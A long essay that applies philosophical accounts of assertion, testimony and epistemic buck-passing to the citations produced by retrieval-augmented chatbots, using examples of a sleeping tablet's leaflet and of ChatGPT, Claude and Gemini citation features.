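# Citing Sources and Passing On the Burden of Proof: Whether Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Can Defer to the Documents They Cite

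## What it means to answer for a claim, and how a language model comes to cite

A retrieval-augmented language model receives documents fetched for a question and generates an answer with those documents in its input. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic work this way when they search the web, and their answers include citations, usually small links to web pages. In conversation, people often answer the question "how do you know?" by naming a source, which also lets them refer anyone who still has doubts to that source. Philosophers call this deferral, or passing the epistemic buck.

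Suppose a woman at dinner says that a certain sleeping tablet is unsafe with alcohol. A friend asks how she knows, and she says it is in the leaflet that came in the box. Normally she would not need to say more. Any doubts the friend still has are about the leaflet, and the manufacturer can answer them. Later the friend asks a chatbot, which makes the same claim in the same words and adds a numbered link to the same leaflet on the manufacturer's website. Has the chatbot met the demand for reasons, as the woman did?

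That depends partly on what she did, and partly on how the link came to be there.

### Assertion, testimony and the duty to give reasons

The woman made an assertion. She put a claim forward as true, which made her answerable for it. Someone who says "If that tablet is unsafe with alcohol, skip the wine" expresses the same claim without putting it forward as true, so they owe nobody a reason for it.

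Philosophers disagree about whether answerability belongs in the definition of assertion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* sets out several rival accounts. Gottlob Frege took an assertion to be the outward sign of a judgment, the inner step of acknowledging that something is true. Other writers define assertion by a rule, but disagree about whether speakers must know what they assert, have justification for it, or only believe it. The commitment view, which the definition above follows, defines assertion by what speakers take on when they assert something. C. S. Peirce thought they became liable to penalties if the claim turned out false and they had no good excuse. Robert Brandom's account includes a duty to defend the claim against legitimate challenges, a duty that a speaker can sometimes meet by deferring to someone else.

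Justificatory responsibility is the duty to give reasons for a claim if someone challenges it, for example by asking "How do you know that?" The duty covers only appropriate challenges, so a speaker need not answer someone who reopens a point the conversation has already settled. A speaker can always end the duty by withdrawing the claim. The duty is weaker for hedged claims, so "I think the tablet is unsafe" requires less defense than "the tablet is definitely unsafe".

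Peter Pagin objects that assertion must involve more than commitment. Someone who formally announces a commitment to its being true that black swans exist has taken on that commitment, but doesn't seem to have asserted that black swans exist. Some defenders of the commitment view, such as Neri Marsili and Mitchell Green, reply that Pagin's test is unreliable, though they accept that assertions do not reduce entirely to their social effects. The dispute doesn't affect the more modest claim that people who assert things normally owe reasons for them. Someone who prefers the knowledge rule can agree, since under that rule it is obviously fair to ask "how do you know?"

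The leaflet involves testimony, which is someone's telling others that something is so, taken as a reason to believe it. Most of what anyone knows about medicine or history comes from testimony, and philosophers disagree about what entitles the hearer to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* starts with two cases: a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter tells you that your team won last night, and a complete stranger tells you the same. Reductionists hold that the hearer needs positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker reliable. They have trouble explaining why a traveller who asks a passer-by for directions seems entitled to believe the answer while knowing almost nothing about the passer-by. Non-reductionists hold that hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have some reason for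 doubt. They must then explain why a reader seems gullible for believing an anonymous blogger just because nothing counts against the blogger.

A chatbot's user is often closer to the blog reader than to the sports reporter's friend, because a web search turns up pages by people the user has never heard of. For a reductionist, then, a link gives the user little justification without some reason to trust the page or the system that picked it. Non-reductionists need less evidence that the page is trustworthy, but their presumption is in favor of what people tell us, and it is not obvious that a chatbot's own sentence counts as a person telling us something.

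### From the question to the cited answer

There are several steps between the friend's question and the numbered link, and the first is deciding whether to search at all. According to *Web search tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's model Claude searches when a request depends on information that is recent or likely to change, such as news and prices. Claude answers directly when the request draws on "stable knowledge", which includes established facts and the fundamentals of science. Asked about a well-known drug and alcohol, it might either search or answer directly.

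If the model does search, it often words the query differently from the user. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein named CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after getting results, send a narrower query about a particular compound.

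The system next places some passages from the results in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a setting for how much search content reaches the model, and with newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write and run a short program that filters the results first. So a warning deep inside a long leaflet may be missing from the prompt when the model starts its answer.

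Then the model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the instructions, the passages, the question, and the answer so far. The model can generate a citation in the same way. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) give a very small example in *How Do LLMs Cite?*. Their prompt contains a question about Uganda's capital and one document, which reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". The instructions tell the model to add a bracketed number if the document is relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without one. Once the model has produced "Kampala", Van Dort and Heuss compare its scores for two possible next tokens, an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence. They use the difference between the scores to measure the model's tendency to cite.

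### Three ways of attaching a citation

Many current systems work roughly like the Kampala example, with the model writing its citations as part of the answer. In the method described in OpenAI's guide to citation formatting, the developer gives every passage in the prompt an identifier and instructs the model to reproduce the right one between special marking characters. Ordinary software then turns these markers into links. The developer can let the model cite whole documents, passages or ranges of lines, and OpenAI recommends passages for most purposes because exact lines are harder for the model to get right. Occasionally, raw markers appear in the middle of sentences where the links should be, as users of GPT-5.2 report in *Unexpected citations from native web search calls*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

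This arrangement alone guarantees nothing about the source, because the model generates identifiers as it does any other text. OpenAI's suggested prompt tells the model never to invent source identifiers, which implies that models can invent them. Software can catch invented identifiers by comparing them with the list of passages in the prompt, which ensures that the remaining links lead to real passages. This check does not establish that a passage supports the sentence that cites it, or that the sentence came from the passage.

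A second method adds citations after the model has finished its response. In *Citation*, Huang and Chang (2023) call this post-hoc citation. An evaluation step picks out the statements that need a source, and a retrieval system looks for one and inserts it. A separate model can test whether a passage implies the sentence it is matched to. The source exists, because it comes from an index of real documents, and it supports the sentence to the extent that the test is reliable. But if the search began only after the model had finished, the source cannot have contributed to the answer. A doctor who gives an opinion and then sends an assistant to find an article that agrees with it is in much the same position. Matching can also use passages that were already in the prompt. The sentence may well have come from them, but the match would look the same if it had not. Van Dort and Heuss point out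 that such tests address whether a source could support the claim, not whether the source caused it.

The remaining method restricts what a citation can point to. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature in which software first splits the supplied documents into sentences. The model then refers to those sentences by position, and the software, not the model, copies the cited words from the document. Anthropic's demonstration document has two sentences, "The grass is green. The sky is blue." A claim about grass comes back with the first sentence attached, along with the positions of its characters in the file. The programmer Simon Willison connects this with an earlier pattern that Matt Yeung named Deterministic Quoting, in which quotations reach the reader without being reworded by the model.

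This guarantee is real but narrow. An earlier edition of Anthropic's documentation describes citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", and an Anthropic tutorial likewise rules out citations to documents or locations that nobody supplied. So the document exists and the quoted words are in it. But the model still chooses which sentence to quote, and it could accurately quote "The grass is green" beside a claim about the sky. The system also does not guarantee a citation for every statement, so the current documentation tells developers who extract data to check that each value has at least one.

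A looser version of the same restriction allows a system to link only to web pages it has opened. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, estimate that between 3 and 13 percent of the web addresses cited by commercial systems had never existed. They suggest that such a restriction may explain why OpenAI's deep research agent invented fewer addresses than Google's, but they could not confirm this without access to the systems' internals.

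### Parametric memory

With all of these methods, the model can still draw on its parametric memory, which is what it can state from its trained weights without any document in view. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they don't record where information came from. A search engine keeps an index that links each result to a page. Huang and Chang point out that training leaves no such link, because it turns text into internal representations with no clear mapping back to individual documents, and because many documents usually influence any one output. A system can look for a page that agrees with a statement from memory, but it generally cannot recover the page the statement was learned from.

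A model still uses this memory when its prompt includes documents. Its weights compute every token, so both its training and the documents affect the answer. In the Kampala example, a model without the document will very probably name the right city, and a model with the document will name the same city and add a citation. Nobody could tell from the second answer whether the document influenced the word "Kampala".

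Van Dort and Heuss raise the same worry about drug interactions, where a model might recall an answer from training and then cite a document that happens to confirm it. Their experiments suggest that answering and citing can happen separately. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question, and the model's internal state as it produced the answer was not among the most decisive influences. They studied only this one small model on short factual questions, and larger models may behave differently.

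Warnings like the one about the tablet appear many times in training data, so the chatbot may link to a leaflet that played no part in its answer. People also cite sources they didn't rely on. The woman may have learned about the tablet from her mother years ago and mentioned the leaflet because it sounded more authoritative.

### What the user sees

The friend sees only the answer and the link. OpenAI gives developers citations within the text, each with an address, a title and a position, and a separate, often longer list of every address the model consulted. Developers who display web results must show the citations as prominent, clickable links. In ChatGPT, a user can open a citation or, on a desktop browser, preview it. A Sources panel lists the cited pages together with other relevant links, so a page's presence there doesn't mean the answer cites it.

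Google's documentation for its Gemini models describes annotations that link part of an answer to a web address. In its example, about the winner of the 2024 European football championship, the annotations link the answer's first sentence to an Al Jazeera page and its second to a UEFA page. The sample program then prints "cited text" for each link. This text is the answer's own sentence, extracted by its position, and not a quotation from the linked page.

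Anthropic does return words from the source. In its developer interface, citations are always on for web search, and each includes an address, a title and up to 150 characters of the cited page. An excerpt that short can leave out part of what it is cited for. In Anthropic's own example, Claude gives Claude Shannon's date of birth and his birthplace, Petoskey in Michigan, and cites Wikipedia for both. The excerpt includes the date but breaks off in a list of Shannon's professions, before any mention of Petoskey. The Wikipedia article may well name the town further down, but a reader would have to open it to find out.

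OpenAI warns ChatGPT users on its help page that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer. This became a little harder for some users in August 2026. Search Engine Roundtable reported in *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026) that the Sources button sometimes moved from the foot of the answer into a three-dot menu.

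## When a speaker may answer a challenge by naming an authority

Many later accounts of why the woman at dinner could answer her friend by naming the leaflet draw on the work of Robert Brandom.

### Brandom's account of deferral

In *Asserting*, an article first published in 1983, Brandom (2019) describes assertion as an act that changes what other people may say and what the speaker must do. He developed the idea in a later book, *Making It Explicit*, which compares conversation to a game in which the players keep score. Each player tracks which claims the others have committed themselves to and which of those they are entitled to make. Wanderer explains and criticises the book in *Brandom's Challenges*.

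Someone who makes an assertion licenses others to repeat the claim on the speaker's say-so and draw conclusions from it. Brandom calls this "an offer to pick up the justificatory check for the reassertions of others". The offer would be empty if the speaker never had to give reasons, so asserting a claim also makes the speaker responsible for justifying it. Brandom holds that the licence and the responsibility match exactly. If nobody could ever challenge a speaker, the speaker would owe no reasons and would have no authority to lend.

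Other people treat a speaker as entitled to a claim by default until someone challenges it. A challenge suspends the entitlement. To win it back, the speaker can assert something else from which the claim follows, which Brandom calls content-based authority, or defer by naming someone else who has asserted the claim, which he calls person-based authority. The speaker can also object to the challenge itself, for instance because the challenger has no reason for doubt.

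Wanderer distinguishes a challenge from a mere request for reasons, which implies no doubt and which a speaker may leave unanswered. A speaker who recognises a challenge and says nothing has in effect refused it, and loses the entitlement just as if they had given a bad answer.

Suppose Anna, a pharmacist, tells Ben that a sleeping tablet is unsafe with alcohol, and Ben repeats this to Carol. "That can't be right," says Carol. "My doctor told me one glass was fine." Ben replies, "Anna told me, and she's a pharmacist." Ben is relying on Anna's offer to answer for people who repeat her claim, without explaining how the tablet works, and Anna now has to answer Carol's challenge.

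The next day Carol puts the challenge to Anna, who answers, "They both slow your breathing, and together they can slow it too far." Ben is now entitled to his claim again, although he hasn't heard this answer and might not be able to give it himself. Anna could also have deferred to the manufacturer, which would have passed Carol's challenge on to them.

But suppose Anna says, "Sorry, I was thinking of a different tablet." She has withdrawn the claim, so Ben no longer has licence to answer Carol by naming her. The claim may still be true, but if Ben keeps saying that the tablet is unsafe, he needs a reason of his own or another authority. The same goes for anyone who relied on Anna through Ben, even if twenty people have repeated his remark, because they all had only Anna's word for it.

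A speaker who defers passes the demand for reasons to someone else without meeting it. If Anna had heard about the tablet from Ben, each could name the other indefinitely and Carol would never hear a reason. Somebody eventually needs grounds other than another person's word.

Ben could instead argue that Anna is probably right because, in his experience, what she says about medicines nearly always turns out to be right. Wanderer points out that someone who argues like this isn't deferring. Anna's remark has become evidence in Ben's own argument, which he must defend. The argument could work even if Anna had no idea how reliable she was. Yet Ben might say "Anna told me" in either case, so we can't tell from his words alone whether he is deferring or offering evidence. Similarly, we can't tell from a link beside a chatbot's sentence whether the chatbot is deferring to the source or using it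 as evidence.

An obvious objection to Brandom is that he grants default entitlement too easily. On his account, Ben may repeat Anna's claim and defer to her even if he knows nothing about her reliability. Reductionists, who think hearers need positive reasons to trust a speaker, will say that this explains why people don't make Ben defend the claim himself, but not why Anna's word makes it any more likely to be true. Brandom can reply that the entitlement is provisional, since a good reason to doubt Anna suspends it, but reductionists reject even a provisional entitlement of this kind.

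Wanderer objects that Brandom describes challenges only from the point of view of a third person keeping score. Suppose Dan hears Anna say the tablet is unsafe and later hears Carol say that one glass is fine. Dan may stop treating Anna's claim as something he can repeat, although Anna and Carol have never met and nobody has asked Anna for anything. Wanderer argues that a challenge activates Anna's duty to defend her claim only if it is addressed to her and she recognises it as addressed to her. He presents this as an addition that Brandom could accept. The addition makes deferral more demanding, because naming an authority then passes the burden on only if challenges can reach that authority.

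### Where the right comes from

Brandom derives the right to defer from the structure of giving and asking for reasons. Other philosophers accept that hearers have the right but explain it differently. Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, sorts their explanations by whether they appeal to the kind of being the hearer relies on, the speech act, or a relationship between speaker and hearer. He also discusses a related right to blame the speaker if the claim turns out to be false.

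In a 2006 paper that Boyd quotes, Sanford Goldberg appeals to the difference between relying on a rational being and relying on an instrument. A faulty thermometer can't be careless, because it has no responsibilities to neglect. When Ben believes Anna, he relies on her to have met her responsibilities, whatever those are. That is why he may refer Carol to her, and why he may complain if Anna was guessing.

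Boyd illustrates the distinctive kind of blame with an artist who fills a park with convincing holograms of cherry blossom. A visitor who is fooled can blame the artist for causing a false belief, but not for doing a poor job of finding out whether the trees were in bloom. This is because the artist never undertook to find out on anyone's behalf, whereas Anna did undertake something like that for Ben.

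Goldberg's explanation has the advantage of not taking sides between reductionists and non-reductionists. Boyd objects that it fits social media badly. Suppose a baseball fan reads that the Blue Jays beat the Royals in a post that has many likes but comes from an unfamiliar account. The fan is relying more on the people who endorsed the post than on its author. If a friend doubts the result, the fan will probably refer the friend to the site rather than name anyone. Boyd concludes that readers have the right to defer such challenges to the whole community, although the original poster still bears most of the responsibility.

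The example may not show this much. The likes may simply be evidence that the score is right, which the fan passes on to the friend. Boyd considers a similar reply, that the community is to blame only as a cause of the false belief. He answers that something can be a cause of a belief and also part of the reader's reason for holding it. That seems correct, but it doesn't follow that the people who pressed "like" owe anyone a defense of the score.

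Some philosophers look instead to the rules of assertion. Goldberg took this approach in later work, and *Testimonial entitlement, norms of assertion, and privacy* (Nickel 2013) reconstructs his argument as follows. Anyone who testifies makes an assertion, and it is improper to assert something without enough support. Speakers and hearers all know that there is some such rule, so hearers may hold speakers to it. One way to do this is to send challenges back to the speaker. Elizabeth Fricker likewise regards the right to believe an assertion as a public good, which speakers can't reserve for hearers they choose.

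Nickel thinks the argument has a gap. People also know the rule that promises must be kept, but that doesn't entitle everyone to enforce every promise. If one person promises another a bottle of vodka and the second forgets about it, it would be strange for a third party to demand delivery. The argument therefore needs the further premise that anyone who hears an assertion may hold the speaker to the rule for assertions. That premise may be true, but it doesn't follow from people sharing the rule.

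In *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, Goldberg (2010) himself raises a difficulty for any theory that ties testimony to assertion. He imagines a speaker with such high standards that even her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions. A hearer who knows her record believes a claim because she speculated that it is true. Goldberg counts this as testimony, although she asserted nothing and never presented herself as an authority.

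The hearer probably could not also defer to her, because if a challenger went to her, she could fairly answer that she was only speculating. People can apparently learn from testimony that nobody has undertaken to defend, so testimony covers more cases than deferral does. Goldberg adds that the further a speech act falls short of assertion, the more work hearers must do to gain knowledge from it. In his example, the hearer does that work by collecting the speaker's record.

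### Assurance, and who may pass the buck

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman compare telling someone something to making a promise. Moran holds that the speaker freely guarantees to the hearer that the claim is true. Hinchman holds that the speaker invites the hearer to trust her, and that the hearer can become entitled to believe her simply by recognising what she intends. This position, called the assurance view, explains well why disbelief can cause offence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who gets directions from a stranger and then asks someone else while the stranger is still watching. The traveller would be embarrassed to catch the stranger's eye, whereas nobody is embarrassed to check a second thermometer.

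A promise gives special rights to the person who receives it, and perhaps an assurance does too. McMyler (2013), in *The epistemic significance of address*, argues that only the people a speaker addresses may answer a challenge by referring it back to the speaker, which he calls passing the epistemic buck. He says this departs from an overwhelming consensus that being addressed makes no difference to what a hearer is justified in believing.

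In Nickel's example, Al tells Cindy that there is gasoline in the lawnmower while Bill stands nearby. Cindy can say "Al told me", but Bill can say only that Al told Cindy. Bill may still have good evidence about the lawnmower, but on McMyler's view he can't answer a challenge by making Al responsible for his belief, as Cindy can, so he must make the case himself.

It therefore matters who counts as an addressee. Nickel reports that, for McMyler, a speaker addresses you if the speaker intends you to believe that you are meant to understand. McMyler applies this definition broadly, so that a student who overhears a professor telling another student about an extended deadline counts as an indirect addressee.

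Nickel's two counterexamples suggest that McMyler's definition of an addressee still doesn't identify who may question a speaker. In the first, a professor who dislikes a student, Brad, announces a deadline in French so that Coraline, a French major, will understand and Brad won't. But Brad speaks fluent French. He is not an addressee by McMyler's definition, yet he surely has as much right as Coraline to question the professor, because information about deadlines belongs to everyone in the class. In the second, a doctor in a hospital elevator discusses a patient with a colleague and openly intends a bystander to understand, perhaps to impress the bystander. The bystander counts as an addressee but may have no right to ask about a confidential matter. Nickel concludes that conventions about privacy determine who may question a speaker, rather than the speaker's intentions.

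Brad's case is difficult for McMyler. If a classmate doubted the deadline, it would be absurd to forbid Brad to reply that the professor had announced it.

The dispute matters less for published sources. Boyd suggests that authors who write for the public can offer an assurance to whoever reads them. Wanderer similarly thinks that assertions in general can address everyone who encounters them without being aimed at anyone in particular. A manufacturer that puts a leaflet in every box is addressing the people who open the boxes, so the woman at dinner may defer to it even on McMyler's view. McMyler's restriction would matter more for someone who cited a leaked memo or another person's letter.

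A more basic problem for the assurance view is that a guarantee doesn't seem to make a claim more likely to be true. A friend who promises to buy lunch can control whether the promise is kept. Wanderer points out that a speaker who says the football club Arsenal has been playing terribly has no such control over whether the claim is true. Nickel adds that a personal guarantee from an unknown scientist would do little to reassure him. Other experts give him a better reason to believe the scientist, because they scrutinise such claims and enforce standards of evidence.

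Vermaire (2020), in *Retraction and Testimonial Justification*, raises a different objection to the view. He interprets Moran, and Angus Ross before him, as holding that testimony justifies a belief when some speaker is responsible for the belief's truth and certain background conditions hold. But a speaker can end that responsibility by saying "I take it back," without calling the original statement false or explaining the retraction. If the hearer can remain justified after that, as Vermaire argues, the justification can't have consisted in the speaker's responsibility.

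Even if this defeats the assurance view as a theory of justified belief, it leaves intact much of what the view implies about deferral. Vermaire himself holds that retraction cancels the rights that came with the original assertion. If Anna simply takes back her remark about the tablet, Ben may still be justified in believing it, but he can't send Carol to her to defend it. He may have other grounds for complaint. In one of Vermaire's examples, someone camps outside a store because a friend said it will give away hats the next morning, and late that night the friend calls to say she is no longer sure. The camper can no longer rely on her word but may reasonably be annoyed.

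### How much responsibility moves

Ben may be able to pass the buck in more than one sense. In *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, Baker and Clark (2017) distinguish a weaker and a stronger notion of buck-passing. Goldberg had used buck-passing to argue that even reductionists can accept that testimonial knowledge is unique. Baker and Clark reply that the stronger notion favors non-reductionism. They also use the stronger notion against Jennifer Lackey, who gives both speaker and hearer an essential role in justification.

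We could apply the distinction between weak and strong buck-passing to Ben. If he passes the buck to Anna in the weak sense, she must answer questions about the tablet, but he must still be able to say why he trusts her. If he passes it in the strong sense, Anna takes over the whole task of justification, and Ben needs no independent case for her reliability. Reductionists can accept only the weak kind, because Ben then keeps his own positive reasons for trusting Anna. So if people really do pass the buck in the strong sense, reductionism is incomplete.

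If Ben had named an anonymous blogger and then refused to say why he trusted the blogger, Carol would have thought him careless. This counts against strong buck-passing, though a defender could say that the blogger's anonymity is a reason for doubt, which removes the default entitlement. Everyday conversation doesn't settle the matter, because people tend to name authorities whose credentials are obvious. When Ben deferred to Anna, for example, he gave Carol a reason to trust her by saying that Anna was a pharmacist.

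### Five conditions of deferral

Five conditions for successful deferral can be reconstructed from these philosophers' accounts: existence, support, reliance, answerability and standing. None of the philosophers lists the conditions, and some would reject part of this reconstruction.

The source must exist. This requirement follows most directly from Brandom's account, in which deferring means naming someone who has asserted the claim. If Ben invents Anna, nobody has licensed him to repeat the claim and Carol has nobody to question. The rival accounts also require a real source, since an invented pharmacist can't assert anything, give an assurance or be relied on.

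The source must also say what the speaker attributes to it. Brandom is again the main authority, because on his account Ben inherits from Anna an entitlement to the claim she made. If she said only that several drinks would be risky, she has not agreed to defend Ben's statement that a single glass is dangerous. Brandom extends the licence to whatever follows from Anna's words, but if Carol doubts that Ben's statement follows, Ben must answer her, since he drew the conclusion.

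Reliance, the condition that the speaker's claim must rest on the source, is one of the two most disputed conditions. Goldberg supports it because he derives the right to defer from the hearer's reliance on someone else. Moran and Hinchman also support it, because they think the hearer accepts an assurance or an invitation to trust. Brandom seems to require less. Wanderer describes him as extending the right to anyone who encounters an assertion, and doesn't say what first led that person to believe the claim.

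Suppose the woman at dinner learned about the tablet from her mother, and later read the leaflet, which made no difference to what she believed. On Brandom's account she can apparently still defer to the manufacturer, because it has made the claim and must defend it. On Goldberg's she can't, because she never relied on the manufacturer to get it right. The accounts disagree partly because "how do you know?" is ambiguous. The friend may be asking who will defend the claim or how the woman came to believe it, and citing the leaflet answers only the first question. Reliance also matters in practice, because if the manufacturer corrected the leaflet, someone who had relied on it would have a reason to reconsider, while the woman might go on believing her mother.

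Answerability requires that someone behind the source can answer a challenge. This condition rests on Brandom's claim that authority comes with a duty to give reasons, and on Wanderer's argument that a challenge must reach the person it is meant for. The assurance view also supports it, since an assurance comes from someone who accepts responsibility. The leaflet meets the condition because its manufacturer can answer for it. It is harder to see how dead authors meet it. Wanderer treats silence as a refusal because the person has recognised the challenge, which a dead author cannot do. Perhaps a publisher or a living expert can answer for them, or perhaps people who cite the dead are often offering evidence rather than deferring.

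The other heavily disputed condition, standing, is that a speaker can pass on justificatory responsibility only if they can bear it. Ben took on this responsibility when he repeated Anna's claim to Carol, but a parrot repeating the same sentence would have had none to pass on. Brandom supports the condition by linking authority to responsibility. Goldberg's distinction between rational beings and instruments supports it less directly, because he uses it to say whom hearers can defer to. Applying the distinction to the one who defers goes beyond his use of it, but the extension is natural, since an instrument that can't neglect a responsibility can't transfer one either.

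Theories based on the rules of assertion may not require standing at all. Boyd observes that they set conditions on the act of testimony but not on who or what performs it. In principle they allow an instrument to testify, which Goldberg's 2006 account rules out.

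## What the person who cites remains responsible for

When Ben answers Carol by naming Anna, he no longer has to show that the sleeping tablet is unsafe with alcohol. But Carol can still ask him whether Anna really said that, and why anyone should take Anna's word about medicines. Ben has to answer both questions himself, because he was the one who attributed the claim to Anna and chose to rely on her.

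### What deferral leaves behind

People can challenge a claim and its attribution separately. *The discourse commitments of illocutionary reportatives* (Faller, 2019) gives two replies to the sentence "Henry said that he did all the work." A listener can answer "That's not true. He did at most a third of it", which disputes Henry's claim, or "That's not true. He didn't say that", which disputes the speaker's report of what he said.

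If Ben heard Anna himself, only he can answer for whether he heard and remembered her correctly. If he only heard from Dan that Anna had said it, he can name Dan, but he should have told Carol that he got it from Dan.

Ben's duty to defend his choice of Anna is more controversial. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that people can have good reasons to believe a claim because they have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. On this view, Ben needn't know any pharmacology, but he needs some reason to think that Anna does. Defenders of strong buck-passing would say that he doesn't owe Carol even that reason. But if Carol replies that Anna lost her licence last year for giving bad advice, Ben can't just send her back to Anna, because Carol now doubts Anna's word. He must address the doubt or stop relying on Anna. So the disagreement is mostly about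 whether Ben owes a reason for trusting Anna from the start, or only once Carol has given him a reason not to.

*The Authority of Citations and Quotations in Academic Papers* (Carrascal, 2014) discusses six questions that the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton proposed for testing appeals to experts. One is what the expert asserted that implies the claim. The other five are about whether to rely on the expert: how credible she is, whether the claim is in her field, whether she is personally trustworthy, whether other experts agree, and whether she has evidence. When a critic raises any of these questions, the burden of proof returns to the person who cited the expert.

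Carrascal doubts that these questions suit academic philosophy, where experts seldom agree and a demand for credentials would exclude young researchers. She thinks writers should choose citations more for their content than for the author's record. That seems right when the reader can judge the cited argument. But such a reader isn't relying on the author's authority, so the example of philosophy doesn't excuse Ben, who can't judge Anna's chemistry and has to rely on her word.

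### Report, endorsement and quotation

What a speaker must answer for also depends on how they bring in the source. The woman at dinner could have cited the tablet's manufacturer in three ways:

- **Report:** "According to the manufacturer, the tablet is unsafe with alcohol."
- **Endorsement:** "The tablet is unsafe with alcohol", followed by a numbered note that leads to the manufacturer's leaflet.
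- **Quotation:** The manufacturer writes, "The tablet is unsafe with alcohol."

Taken literally, the report commits her only to the claim that the manufacturer gave this warning. If it did, her report was correct even if later trials show that the tablet is harmless with alcohol. Her report was false if the manufacturer never gave the warning, even if the tablet is dangerous.

Some languages mark this difference in their grammar. Speakers of Cuzco Quechua, in Peru, can add an ending to show that they got a claim from someone else. In one of Faller's examples, a speaker uses it to say that some people left him money, then adds, without seeming to contradict himself, that they didn't leave him a single sol. Faller explains this with the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the animator, who produces the words, and the principal, whose position they express. The ending shows that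 the principal is someone other than the speaker. Pancheva and Rudin, who build on Faller's account, hold that a speaker who makes a statement commits to the claim that the principal is committed to it. When the principal is someone else, the speaker in effect commits to that person having made the claim.

In practice, though, people usually report a claim because they want the hearer to accept it. In another of Faller's examples, a father is looking for his son. A man tells him, using the same ending, that someone took the boy to a distant highland, and the father goes there and finds him. Faller argues that people expect one another to voice disagreement immediately, so a speaker who passes on a claim without showing doubt seems to be proposing it as true. If the friend at dinner asks whether she can have wine with the tablet, and the woman answers "According to the manufacturer, it's unsafe",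 the friend will reasonably take this as a no. The woman is then also committed to the claim, though less strongly than if she had simply asserted it.

There is some experimental evidence for both sides. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) mentions a study by Ross and Pavlick, using 1,500 sentence pairs and 137 verbs, which found that people tend to treat what follows such verbs as true. But a vague source does seem to weaken a speaker's commitment. In *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* (2021), Mahr and Csibra asked 427 people to read short stories in which two speakers disagreed about an event, such as the score of a basketball game. Some speakers said they had seen it, some said "Somebody told me", and some gave no source. Participants rated how much they believed each speaker, then learned that both were wrong and rated how much they blamed each for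 misleading them. On six-point scales, "Somebody told me" lowered belief by about 1.7 points and blame by about 1.5, compared with giving no source. A named expert might have a different effect, since, as Mahr and Csibra point out, your doctor may know more about your symptoms than you do.

An endorsement commits the woman both to the claim and to its being in the leaflet. The linguist John Sinclair's term for this is averral, which appears in a text in UEFAP's *Reading*, an exercise for students of academic English. Writers of non-fiction aver every statement that they don't attribute to someone else, and they still aver a sentence if they only put a note at the end of it. The University of Oxford's *Incorporating Scholarship into your Writing* adds that citing a source only in a note suggests that the information is widely accepted and that it doesn't matter who said it.

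If the manufacturer is wrong, so is the woman, and she has to withdraw her claim. She may have a good excuse, and can fairly complain about the manufacturer, but she can't say she was only reporting what it said. If the manufacturer never gave the warning, she has to withdraw the citation, but she may keep the claim if she has other grounds for it.

A quotation commits her to the manufacturer's exact words. Like her report, it can still be accurate if the manufacturer was wrong, but it is easier to get wrong. If the leaflet reads "Do not drink alcohol while taking this medicine", her report is roughly accurate but her quotation is false. People also quote to persuade. Carrascal distinguishes between displaying an expert's words and invoking the expert's authority as a reason to believe them. A writer who does both is committed to the claim as well as the wording. The same sentence can be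 used for either purpose. Under the guidelines in *FactAppeal* (2025), a study of news writing, annotators decide whether a journalist is merely covering someone's remarks or using them as evidence for a fact.

Chatbot answers usually take the form of an endorsement, to judge by the examples in the companies' own documentation. Google's answer about the football championship and Anthropic's about Claude Shannon both state their claims outright and attach a source. Whether a chatbot can commit itself to anything is a separate question. A person who wrote the same sentence with the same link would be responsible for both the claim and the citation, and readers are used to interpreting cited claims that way. They may also take the citation as a sign that the claim is well established, even when it links to a single blog post.

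### Citations that are not offered as support

Writers sometimes cite for reasons other than deferring to a source. Carrascal quotes a list of reasons by Willard, another theorist of argument, which includes acknowledging debts, identifying allies and opponents, illustrating claims, displaying competence and pleasing journal editors. Writers also cite to help readers find a document or learn more about the background.

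These uses leave the writer with less to defend. Someone who credits a colleague with an idea must name the right colleague, but needn't show that the idea is correct. Someone who writes "the dosage table is in the leaflet" must be right about where the table is. In one of Carrascal's examples, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argues that minds shaped by evolution should mostly produce true beliefs. He cites Stich for possible cases where biased thinking is useful, and then calls such cases marginal. Sperber is responsible for understanding Stich correctly, but he isn't relying on Stich's authority, so he couldn't answer a challenge to his main claim by citing Stich.

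A bracketed name or a numbered link looks the same whatever its purpose. According to Carrascal, readers tend to presume that a quotation is true simply because the writer chose it, which leaves them with the burden of disproving it. Long rows of citations make this worse. Her example is Mercier and Sperber's claim that the main function of reasoning is argumentative, which they support with a string of other works. A reader who wanted to refute the claim would have to check whether each work supports it and then whether each is right.

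A system can link to a page without attributing any claim to it. For example, ChatGPT's Sources panel includes pages that the answer doesn't cite, so if a user opens one and finds nothing about the claim, the system hasn't made a false attribution.

### Sources that can deny what they said

Ben may repeat Anna's words accurately and still be unable to defer to her, because she can deny that she meant what he took her to mean. Peet, in *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability* (2015), describes a party host who keeps some craft lagers outside for himself and tells Sally, a new student, that "every beer is in the fridge". When someone finds the lagers, the host says he had heard Sally was vegan and meant every beer a vegan could drink.

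Peet calls this the mismatch move. He argues that when a speaker can plausibly make it, the speaker has not publicly undertaken to defend what the hearer understood, so the hearer gains no right to pass the buck. Suppose Sally tells another guest that all the beer is in the fridge, and the guest holds up a lager from outside. Sally can send the guest to the host, but the host will reply that he never said that, so nobody else will defend her claim.

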